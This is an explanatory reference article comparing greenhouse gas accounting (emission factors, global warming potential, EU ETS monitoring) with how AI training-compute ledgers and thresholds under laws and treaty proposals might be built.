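# Greenhouse gas accounting as a template for AI compute ledgers

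## What emissions ledgers record and what a compute ledger would record

Greenhouse gas accounting is the practice of assigning emissions to facilities, companies and countries. An inventory lists all of an entity's emissions in a given year, by source and gas. Compilers express the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide judged to have the same warming effect as a given amount of another gas. National inventories started to become common in the late 1980s, and treaties, trading systems and corporate reports now depend on them.

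AI policy often focuses on compute, the computing work that goes into a model. Several laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations, and a few research groups have drafted treaties that would ban training above such a threshold. Applying either kind of rule requires a compute ledger, a record that assigns amounts of compute to a site, company, country or training run. Emissions accounting is an obvious guide because regulators have spent three decades deciding which emissions to assign to whom.

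Few published works compare compute accounting with carbon accounting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did so in passing, observing that compute had no generally accepted accounting standard, while money, energy and carbon emissions did. It called on standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to start writing one. CSET wanted better bookkeeping and oversight, not a cap. It did not work out which carbon rules would carry over to compute, and most of what one can say about that is inference.

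### The inventory calculation

Inventory compilers mostly calculate emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. They take a quantity that somebody already counts, such as fuel burned or animals kept, and multiply it by the average emissions that go with one unit of it:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

*Activity Data & Emission Factors*, a guide from CCAFS, an international research programme on climate and farming, gives 250 beef cattle and 80 days of flooding on a rice paddy as examples of activity data. The corresponding emission factors are the methane from one animal and from one day of flooding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that writes the methods countries use, publishes default factors for every sector. Under its guidelines for national inventories, a country using the simplest method needs to supply only its activity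 data (IPCC, 2006). A country with better information can use its own factors.

The same arithmetic is used at three levels. The lowest is the installation, a fixed technical unit, such as a power plant, that an emissions trading system regulates as one site. Its operator, the person or company that runs it and answers for its emissions, does the calculation for each fuel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), the monitoring rulebook of the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), adds a third term. The operator multiplies the fuel burned, in terajoules, by an emission factor, in tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, and by an oxidation factor, the fraction of the carbon that turns into CO2. With an illustrative emission factor of 56 and oxidation factor of 0.995, a boiler that burns 1,000 terajoules of gas in a year emits 1,000 × 56 × 0.995 = 55,720 tonnes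 of CO2. For emissions from a chemical reaction other than burning, as when limestone breaks down in a cement kiln, the operator starts from tonnes of material instead of terajoules and uses a conversion factor instead of the oxidation factor.

A company uses the same multiplication for each of its sites and adds up the results. It also has to choose which emissions to count, because companies own parts of other companies, rent equipment and buy electricity. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used corporate reporting standard, divides a company's emissions into Scope 1 (direct emissions), Scope 2 (emissions from producing the energy it buys) and Scope 3 (all other emissions in its value chain).

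*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater et al., 2019), a chapter of the IPCC's 2019 update to its guidelines, defines a national inventory as covering the greenhouse gas emissions and removals that occur during a calendar year within a country's territory and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Compilers add up sub-categories, such as cars within transport, to get a national total. They exclude emissions from fuel used by international ships and aircraft, which they report separately. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Paris Agreement requires every party to provide such an inventory regularly.

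Goodwin and colleagues advise compilers of national totals to use national statistics where they can, with facility reports as a further input. A country's total is not normally the sum of its companies' reports. The three levels share a formula and a unit, but they use different data and set different boundaries for which emissions they count.

### Cap ledgers and disclosure ledgers

How the compiler must handle overlaps depends on the ledger's purpose. In the EU ETS, an operator has to hand over one allowance, a tradable permit to emit one tonne of CO2e, for each tonne in its report. If two operators report the same tonne, both hand over an allowance for it, and if neither reports it, it isn't counted against the cap. A ledger that enforces a cap therefore needs a rule that assigns every tonne to exactly one operator's report, even if the assignment is a little artificial.

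National inventories, against which the Kyoto Protocol set its limits, contain several such rules. Goodwin and colleagues give the example of road fuel, whose emissions are assigned to the country where the driver buys it, not the country where the vehicle goes. A lorry that fills up in Luxembourg and crosses France adds to Luxembourg's total. Inventories follow this rule because statistics on fuel sales are widely available and usually much more accurate than data on where vehicles burn the fuel. When a power station burns wood, the compiler records the CO2 under land use, as a loss of carbon from the forest, and lists it in the energy sector only as an information item outside the sector's total. This avoids counting the same carbon both when the tree is felled and when the wood is burned.

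Corporate reports, by contrast, can count the same tonne more than once. A tonne from a coal plant is a direct emission of the generating company. It is also part of the purchased energy of a factory that runs on the plant's electricity, and part of the value chain of the shop that sells the factory's goods. All three companies report it, and the sum of all corporate reports exceeds world emissions. This repetition is acceptable because the reports are meant to disclose influence, and each of the three companies could do something to reduce that tonne. It would be an error to use the same figures to allocate permits or to count them as used.

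The purpose also affects what compilers do when they are unsure. The IPCC says its guidelines aim for accurate estimates, neither too high nor too low as far as anyone can judge, rather than conservative ones. Where compliance depends on a number, rule-makers would rather it be too high than too low. Under Kyoto, when expert reviewers could not agree with a country's estimate, they substituted one that ensured its emissions were not understated. The European Commission's EU ETS regulation likewise defines "conservative" as a set of assumptions that rules out underestimating the year's emissions.

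A compute ledger would presumably face the same choice of purpose. If its purpose is to inform, a cloud company and its customer can both list the same operations, the company because it ran them and the customer because it ordered them. If the ledger is used to enforce a limit on the total compute that companies or countries may use, the rules must assign those operations to one of the two. They must also include a fallback for missing logs, such as assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

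### FLOP and training compute

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second at a common level of numerical precision. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year at that speed would take roughly 10,000 of these chips. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they would need more chips.

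The calculation resembles the one for a boiler, with chips multiplied by hours in place of fuel and operations per chip-hour in place of the emission factor. No source explicitly proposes this mapping, and the second substitution is inexact. The carbon content of gas is a physical property that a laboratory can test, while the operations a chip performs in an hour depend on the software, the numerical precision and how long the chip waits for data.

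Activity data for compute exist, but in no common form. CSET found that many large companies log compute by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers tools for tracking their use. It also found that many tools estimate usage rather than measure it, and that developers who report on a final training run usually leave out earlier runs. Outsiders can see less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could verify an AI treaty, cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

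Heim and Koessler also noted, in 2024, that there was no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. They thought the exact details were not critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for the use they recommend, a threshold that serves as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention. It is less reasonable for a prohibition, where a difference of ten per cent can separate a legal run from an illegal one. There is also no agreement on which operations to count. A recital of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model), while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

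### Where compute limits stand

Current laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold to give safety information to the public or the state.

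Bans on training above a set amount of compute have only been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for their verification, and four of them specify a threshold for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the lowest. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the ban at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both set it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

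| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, evaluation and security duties | Law |
| California and New York acts | 10^26 | Safety disclosure duties | Law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notification of the government | Revoked 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 / 10^24 | Approval and monitoring / prohibition | Proposal |
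| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 / 10^27 | Licence / prohibition | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^25 / 10^27 | Licence / prohibition | Proposal |

As far as the public record shows in October 2026, no law or treaty in force forbids a training run because of its size. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) still treat all eight schemes as proposals.

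The prohibitions' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about five years of growth in the largest training runs at the fourfold annual rate that Heim and Koessler report. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Their ban would already cover a repeat of the training runs for some well-known open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24.

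### Sum and concentration

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so ten power plants that emit 100,000 tonnes each warm the planet as much as one that emits a million. Emissions accounting is built around the total for this reason. An operator can therefore buy an allowance from someone else, a country can offset an increase in one sector with a cut in another, and leaving a small plant out of the inventory causes only a small error.

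A per-run threshold applies to the compute used to train a single model. Ten developers who each train a model with 10^25 FLOP have together used 10^26, but none of them has trained a model with that much compute. The case for a threshold rests on what Heim and Koessler call scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves with training compute. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, or if they pursue the wrong objectives. On this reasoning, ten smaller models pose different risks from one large one, and a national total of operations gives little information about either.

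The following points about a compute ledger are inferences from the structure of the two problems. The ledger needs an account for each training run, which emissions inventories lack, and that account has to follow the run across sites, owners and borders. Accounting by calendar year no longer works, because a run that starts in October and ends in March is still one run. Trading allowances doesn't make sense either, because a developer that buys another's unused allowance still ends up with the larger model. Even a small gap in the record can matter a great deal, since a single unreported site may put a run over the limit.

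If two developers train on the same purchased data, the operations that produced the data contributed to both models, so it is not obviously wrong to count them in full towards each. By contrast, counting the same tonnes of emissions twice under a cap would clearly be a mistake.

Another difference is that emissions cause the warming that the cap is there to limit, whereas training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Heim and Koessler concede. They cite Hooker (2024), who doubts that compute tracks risk well and expects thresholds to go out of date quickly. They answer that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, then use the examination to decide what the developer must do. But they accept that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A perfectly accurate compute ledger could therefore become a worse guide to danger each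 year, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

The emissions template would fit compute far better if a cap limited the total compute each company or country could use over a period. None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate works this way. The nearest are limits on processing speed, which Miotti and colleagues set at 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10^20. Hardware running continuously at Aguirre's limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations. At the limit of Miotti and colleagues, it would take just over three years. Scher and colleagues would set a lower limit, forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. These rules limit the capacity to train,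 so a register of equipment would serve them better than a count of operations.

### A worked case

To illustrate the choices, suppose developer D, in country A, trains one model with 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, split across two sites. One site, in country B, is a joint venture between D and a cloud company, C. D also buys non-public synthetic data from another developer, E.

| Operations | Amount (FLOP) | Where | Who owns and runs the site |
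|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first part | 6 × 10^25 | Country A | D |
| Training, second part | 4 × 10^25 | Country B | C operates it and owns 60%; D owns 40% |
| Generating the synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | Country A | E |

Some of the rules above clearly apply to this model. It is ten times over the EU's presumption threshold. The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have forbidden it, and those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would have required a licence.

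It is hard to say who has passed a threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither training site performed that many, and neither country hosted that many. A reaches 7 × 10^25 even with E's operations included, and B reaches 4 × 10^25. The training run comes to exactly 10^26, so a rule that applies only above that number does not cover it unless E's operations count towards D's model, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. D's own total depends on how much of the site in B belongs in its ledger, because D owns two-fifths of the site but C runs it.

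## A common unit: global warming potential and the FLOP

An inventory covers several gases, so limiting the total requires a way to add them up. Kilogram for kilogram, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but most of it leaves the air within two decades. Inventory compilers multiply the mass of each gas by a conversion factor and sum the results in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). Climate agreements use each gas's global warming potential (GWP) as the factor.

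### The formula and its time horizon

Suppose a plant releases one kilogram of a gas today. For as long as the gas stays in the air it adds to the energy the planet retains, an effect that climate scientists call radiative forcing (RF) and measure in watts per square metre. GWP adds up that forcing over a chosen number of years, H, and divides it by the same sum for one kilogram of CO2:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ RF_CO2(t) dt

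The IPCC (2021) gives both sums for methane in its Sixth Assessment Report, in trillionths of a watt-year per square metre per kilogram:

| Horizon | Methane | CO2 | GWP of methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years, so its cumulative radiative forcing hardly grows after the first century. Much of the CO2 is still in the atmosphere then, and its cumulative forcing keeps rising. Methane's global warming potential, which is measured relative to the same mass of CO2, therefore falls as the time horizon gets longer.

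The choice of row can reverse a decision, and it can't be made on physical grounds alone. If a company can afford to stop either 10 tonnes of methane or 500 tonnes of CO2, the methane counts as 812 tonnes of CO2 over 20 years but only 279 over a century. Cutting the methane is therefore the better choice for someone worried about the next few decades, but not for someone worried about the year 2126. Governments settled on 100 years in the 1990s. According to *Common metrics*, a history of these decisions by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the convention's scientific advisory body acknowledged in 2011 that GWP had not been designed with any particular policy goal in mind and that the 100-year version has limitations for short-lived gases.

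### Revisions to the methane value

The 100-year value for methane has changed with successive IPCC assessments. The table applies the main values to a plant that emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 and 10 tonnes of methane in a year.

| IPCC assessment | 100-year GWP of methane | Plant's total (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 1,210 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 1,250 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 1,280 |
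| Sixth (2021), non-fossil methane | 27.0 | 1,270 |
| Sixth (2021), fossil methane | 29.8 | 1,298 |

The plant's reported emissions rise by 70 tonnes, or almost 6 per cent, between the first row and the third, though it released exactly the same gases. For a dairy farm, whose emissions are largely methane, the increase would be closer to one third.

Some revisions reflect a change of method. Warming weakens the ability of land and sea to absorb carbon. The standard models of CO2 already included that feedback, but the calculation for methane did not. According to an IPCC presentation to negotiators, the Sixth Assessment added it to the other gases by default, so that the numerator and denominator of the global warming potential both include it.

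The Sixth Assessment gives two values for methane, 27.0 and 29.8, because methane eventually turns into CO2, and when the methane comes from fossil sources, that adds carbon to the air. The IPCC illustrated this with 1,000 tonnes of carbon, of which 20 are emitted as methane (26.7 tonnes of the gas) and 980 as CO2. A compiler can count all 1,000 tonnes as CO2 and apply 27.0 to the methane, or count only 980 as CO2 and apply 29.8. Both methods give 4,388 tonnes of CO2e. Counting all 1,000 tonnes as CO2 and also applying 29.8 would count the methane's carbon twice. For this reason, the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* assigns 29.8 to fossil methane from leaks and industrial processes, but 27.0 to methane from burning fossil fuel.

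### How Kyoto and Paris fix the values

Governments adopt a set of global warming potentials by decision, and those values stay in force until another decision replaces them, so a new IPCC report does not by itself change any country's official total. Governments chose the Second Assessment Report's values for the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period (2008–2012) and the Fourth's for the second (2013–2020). Under Article 5(3) of the Protocol, a revised value could apply only to commitment periods adopted after the revision, which protected targets that countries had already accepted.

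For a while, countries used different values. From 2015, industrialised countries had to use the Fourth Assessment's value of 25 for methane when reporting under the convention, while the 2002 guidance for developing countries still specified the Second Assessment's 21. A tonne of methane therefore counted for 19 per cent more in a German inventory than in an Indian one. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules adopted the Fifth Assessment's values for everyone, and a clarification in 2021 excluded that report's separate figure for fossil methane. In 2022, governments extended the same values to all reporting under the convention, with a deadline of 31 December 2024.

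The process is slow. The Fifth Assessment's values took 11 years to become compulsory for everyone, and countries still use them in 2026, five years after the Sixth came out. The UNFCCC expects talks on common metrics to resume in 2027, and governments have agreed to consider an update by 2028. Meanwhile, a country may publish a second total in another metric if it states the values and the IPCC report they came from.

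### Global temperature potential and GWP*

GWP adds up forcing over the whole period, but the Paris goals are about temperature. Global temperature change potential (GTP) compares how much warmer a kilogram of each gas leaves the planet at the end of the chosen period. The IPCC gives methane a GTP of 11 after 50 years and 5.38 after 100, because most of the warming from a burst of methane has faded by then. Using 5.38 lowers the plant's total to 1,054 tonnes.

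GTP suits a policy that aims at a peak temperature in a known year. But the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, argues that GTP is more uncertain than GWP and that its horizon has to match the date of the temperature target. The institute prefers the 100-year GWP for setting priorities. It rejects the 20-year GWP because it ignores everything a gas does after year 20 and so gives a poor picture of mid-century totals.

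GWP* starts from another complaint. A herd of constant size emits methane every year, but the old methane decays at about the rate the new methane arrives, so the herd adds little further warming. A power station with constant CO2 emissions keeps adding to the stock. An ordinary GWP treats the two alike. The UNFCCC (2023) describes GWP* as a combination of a pulse approach, which looks at emissions, and a step approach, which looks at changes in their level. One widely used version is:

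CO2 warming-equivalent = GWP100 × (4 × emissions now − 3.75 × emissions 20 years ago)

With a GWP of 28, a farm that has emitted 10 tonnes of methane a year for decades gets 28 × (40 − 37.5) = 70 tonnes, instead of the usual 280. A farm that has cut its emissions from 10 tonnes to 8 gets minus 154. A new farm that emits 10 tonnes gets 1,120.

These results follow global temperature more closely, but they would be hard to defend as each emitter's share of a limit. A new farm is counted as emitting 16 times as much as an established farm with the same herd, because the established farm polluted heavily in the past. Among countries, GWP* would favour those whose herds grew large long ago. It is therefore better at describing how total emissions affect the climate than at dividing that total between emitters.

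The Clean Air Task Force's *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics* calls the single 100-year factor simplistic and sometimes misleading, but holds that policies affecting both gases need some such factor. Governments take much the same position and keep the 100-year GWP as the official unit.

### Operations of different precision

A compute ledger counts only operations, but operations differ too. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and with fewer bits the arithmetic is less exact but faster. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that each halving of the bits typically doubles the speed on the same hardware. It describes 16 bits as the industry standard, as far as outsiders can tell,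 and 8 bits as promising.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. Under this counting rule, the same chips running for the same hours can register twice as much compute in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

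US export controls on AI chips use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Scher and colleagues give the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform 494.5 trillion steps per second in 16-bit, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit it can perform twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is still 15,824.

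The table compares the two approaches for 10,000 H100s training a model for 15 days at half their rated speed, the utilisation the European Commission assumes in its H100 example.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 1,978 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.28 × 10^25 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (above 10^25) | No | Yes |
| TPP per chip | 15,824 | 15,824 |
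| Training compute × bit length | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

The last row is this reference's own extension of the TPP idea to a whole training run. None of the thresholds compared in the previous section uses it. A law that did would have to restate its limits, so a limit of 10^25 16-bit operations would become 1.6 × 10^26.

TPP is the better unit for measuring machines, because it gives the same answer for the same machines. But a training threshold is meant to track what the model can do, and for that purpose the JRC study favours counting operations without adjusting for bit length. Erben and colleagues report that, for equal numbers of operations, a model trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. If the same holds at 8 bits, the 8-bit run in the table has done twice as much useful training, and the Commission is right to record twice as much. Multiplying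 by bit length would hide the difference. It is still unclear how low the bit length can go before the arithmetic becomes too crude for each operation to count in full.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The 8-bit run above would count as 1.28 × 10^25. A 32-bit run of 6 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^25 if equivalence scales with bit length, which the draft does not specify. Any error is likely to be an overcount, as with the conservative estimates in emissions trading.

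The choice of unit can also decide a borderline case. Suppose developer D, whose model took 10^26 operations across two sites, used 16-bit arithmetic at the first site and 8-bit at the second. The total stays at 10^26 under both the Commission's rule and the draft treaty's. If operations are weighted by bit length, the second site's 4 × 10^25 operations count as 2 × 10^25, and the model's total falls to 8 × 10^25. Adding the 10^25 operations behind the purchased data, if they were in 16-bit, would bring the total to 9 × 10^25, which no longer passes a threshold of 10^26.

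### H100-equivalents

Limits on hardware also need a common unit, because a data centre may hold several generations of chips. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, which expresses the capacity of a chip or cluster as a number of Nvidia H100s. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The older Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents.

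The H100 is the reference for compute, as CO2 is for GWP, but it is a more stable one. The warming effect assigned to a kilogram of CO2 has changed over the years because it depends on what else is in the air and on how scientists model it. The H100's rated speed is fixed, and a register of equipment could keep using it as the unit long after the last H100 has been scrapped.

Training depends on a chip's memory as well as its speed, and a group of machines with plenty of memory could take part in a secret run spread over many places. Scher and colleagues therefore apply their limit of 16 H100s to memory as well as computing capacity, which caps an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. For A100s with 40 gigabytes each, the computing limit would allow 50 chips and the memory limit only 32. So even a proposal built on H100-equivalents uses more than one conversion factor.

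### One-bit models

The hardest case for any unit is a network whose numbers are each reduced to a single bit. BitNet, an experimental design of this type, replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Training compute for an ordinary language model is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for a large one-bit model.

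For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while 0.16ND gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

A footnote in the study derives the smaller figure from electricity use, not from a count of operations. One multiplication and one addition consume 7.66 trillionths of a joule in 16-bit and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16. The footnote presents the result as an estimate for running a BitNet model, but the main text applies it to training. The study itself recommends calculating the operations such models actually perform, which an energy ratio doesn't do. A threshold is also supposed to track the capability that the arithmetic produces rather than the energy it uses. If one-bit training ever works well at large scale, a ledger that used 0.16ND would give the largest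 discount to the method that gets the most capability from each unit of electricity.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms change the value of an operation as well, so 10^25 operations buy more in 2026 than they did in 2023. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is the amount of compute that developers would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a chosen base year:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year

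The best-known estimate of the gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If the trend continued after 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of about 2.3 × 10^26 by 2023 standards, but because the uncertainty compounds each year, the range is 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27.

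Better data won't easily narrow the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. Erben and colleagues note that testing algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Estimates also depend on the task being tested. A new method may halve the compute needed to predict text but save much more, or much less, in mathematics or programming. Effective compute therefore shares GWP's weakness, since science can't settle which yardstick to use, and its error is far larger. Estimates of methane's 100-year value moved by a third in 18 years, while estimates for three years of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 25.

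### Would a frozen conversion table work?

Climate negotiators handle an imperfect metric by keeping its values fixed between scheduled reviews. Everyone uses the same table and knows in advance what it contains. None of the proposals discussed here applies this system to compute, so what follows is inference, though several address the related problem of updating thresholds.

A frozen table would work well for hardware. It would list each chip's rating in H100-equivalents, and an authority would add a row whenever a manufacturer released a new chip. Existing rows would rarely need to change.

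Numerical precision is harder to weight, because developers can respond by switching to whichever number format has the lowest weight, whereas nobody can redesign methane to lower its GWP. Low weights would therefore encourage more of the training they undercount. This makes the Commission's equal weighting a reasonable default, with a discount only where experiments show that operations in a given format contribute less. The same default would cover formats that appear between reviews.

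Algorithmic efficiency changes too quickly for a fixed conversion table. At the central estimate, a conversion factor fixed for one year would be off by a factor of 2.8 by the end of it, and one fixed for the 11 years that the Fifth Assessment's values took to be adopted would be meaningless. Leaving the unit alone and moving the threshold is simpler. The European Commission must already adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technology requires it, though on no fixed timetable.

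The proposals disagree on which way to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they would roughly double it every six months as training runs grow. They would lower it to keep up with better algorithms only as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models. A treaty that bans a dangerous level of capability would have to lower it, as Koopmanschap and Barten concluded. An expert panel could measure both trends, but it wouldn't know which one to follow until someone decided what the threshold was for.

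Erben and colleagues warn that developers could time their projects around scheduled reviews, or disclose information selectively to influence the result. They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which could still publish projected ranges so that a company planning a run of two to six months knows roughly what to expect. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

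Under Kyoto, new global warming potential values apply only to later commitments. A similar rule for compute thresholds would be fair to a developer halfway through a run planned under the old threshold, but without a time limit it would also reward anyone who started a very long run just before the threshold was lowered. A compute rule could protect runs already registered, but only up to the amount of compute the developer had declared.

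National inventories record the tonnes of each gas separately and convert them to CO2e at the end, so compilers can recalculate earlier years when methane's global warming potential changes. This may be the most useful practice for a compute ledger to borrow. The ledger could record the chip type, the hours, and the number of operations performed in each number format, and apply any weights at the end. If regulators later decided that an 8-bit operation should count as three-quarters of a 16-bit one, they could apply the new weight to old runs without asking developers to reconstruct their logs.

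## Counting at the installation: the EU Emissions Trading System and the data centre

The EU ETS collects its data installation by installation. Suppose the gas boiler described earlier, which burns 1,000 terajoules of gas a year and emits 55,720 tonnes of CO2, supplies a district heating network.

The operator needs a permit before it burns any gas. The ETS directive requires one for combustion sites with a rated thermal input (the rate at which their equipment can burn fuel) above 20 megawatts. This boiler averages about 32 megawatts over the year, so it qualifies. The operator must also write a monitoring plan that lists each fuel, meter and calculation factor, and get the national authority to approve it in advance.

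During the calendar year the operator meters its gas, or relies on the supplier's invoices if the supplier is independent. By 31 March of the next year it submits an emissions report that an accredited verifier has checked. By 30 September it surrenders 55,720 allowances. If it surrenders only 55,000, it pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, for each of the 720 tonnes not covered. The authorities also publish its name. It still owes the 720 allowances, so it can't avoid the cap by paying the penalty.

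### The site boundary

An installation is the stationary unit where the regulated activity takes place, plus any directly associated activities on the same site that have a technical connection to it and could affect emissions. The test is physical, so a change of owner doesn't change the installation's boundary.

To apply the 20-megawatt threshold, the authority adds up the rated input of every fuel-burning unit on the site, leaving out those below 3 megawatts. If the total passes the threshold, the permit covers the small units too. Replacing a 30-megawatt boiler with three of 10 megawatts therefore wouldn't take a site out of the system, but replacing it with ten of 2.9 megawatts would, because none of them would count toward the total.

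The operator counts emissions within the boundary from normal running, start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies. It leaves out vehicles, and it doesn't count the emissions from electricity it buys, because the power station reports those.

A large data centre could fall under these rules because of its backup generators. If 20,000 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 28 megawatts of electricity, diesel generators able to replace that supply would burn fuel at a rate of about 70 megawatts. The site would need a permit even if the generators ran for only a few hours a year. Its ETS report would cover the diesel but not the training.

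### Calculation and continuous measurement

Most operators multiply activity data by emission factors, as the first section described. Operators whose products contain much of the carbon can use a mass balance instead. A steelworks adds up the carbon entering the site, subtracts the carbon leaving in products and by-products, and treats the difference as emitted CO2. If 100,000 tonnes of carbon enter and 10,000 leave in products and by-products, the other 90,000 tonnes count as about 330,000 tonnes of CO2.

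The alternative is to put instruments in the chimney. They record the concentration of the gas and the flow of exhaust, and the operator adds up the hours:

annual emissions = sum over all hours of (concentration × exhaust flow)

Operators must use this method for nitrous oxide and may choose it for CO2, but those who choose it for CO2 also check the result against a calculation. When a concentration reading is missing, the operator substitutes the average concentration plus two standard deviations. If the average is 180 grams per cubic metre and the standard deviation is 10, the operator enters 200. An operator with a broken instrument therefore usually has to surrender extra allowances, which gives it a reason to repair the instrument quickly.

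### Size categories and accuracy tiers

Larger installations have to measure more accurately. The monitoring regulation sorts them by their average verified emissions in the previous trading period:

- Category A: up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2e a year
- Category B: more than 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes
- Category C: more than 500,000 tonnes

It then sets accuracy requirements, called tiers, for each input to the calculation. These are the permitted uncertainties for the quantity of fuel burned and for CO2 measured in the chimney:

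| Tier | Fuel quantity | CO2 measured in the chimney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

The European Commission defines uncertainty as a range that contains 95 per cent of the values one could reasonably infer. The range accounts for both systematic and random errors, so an operator must consider whether its meter consistently reads low as well as how much the readings scatter.

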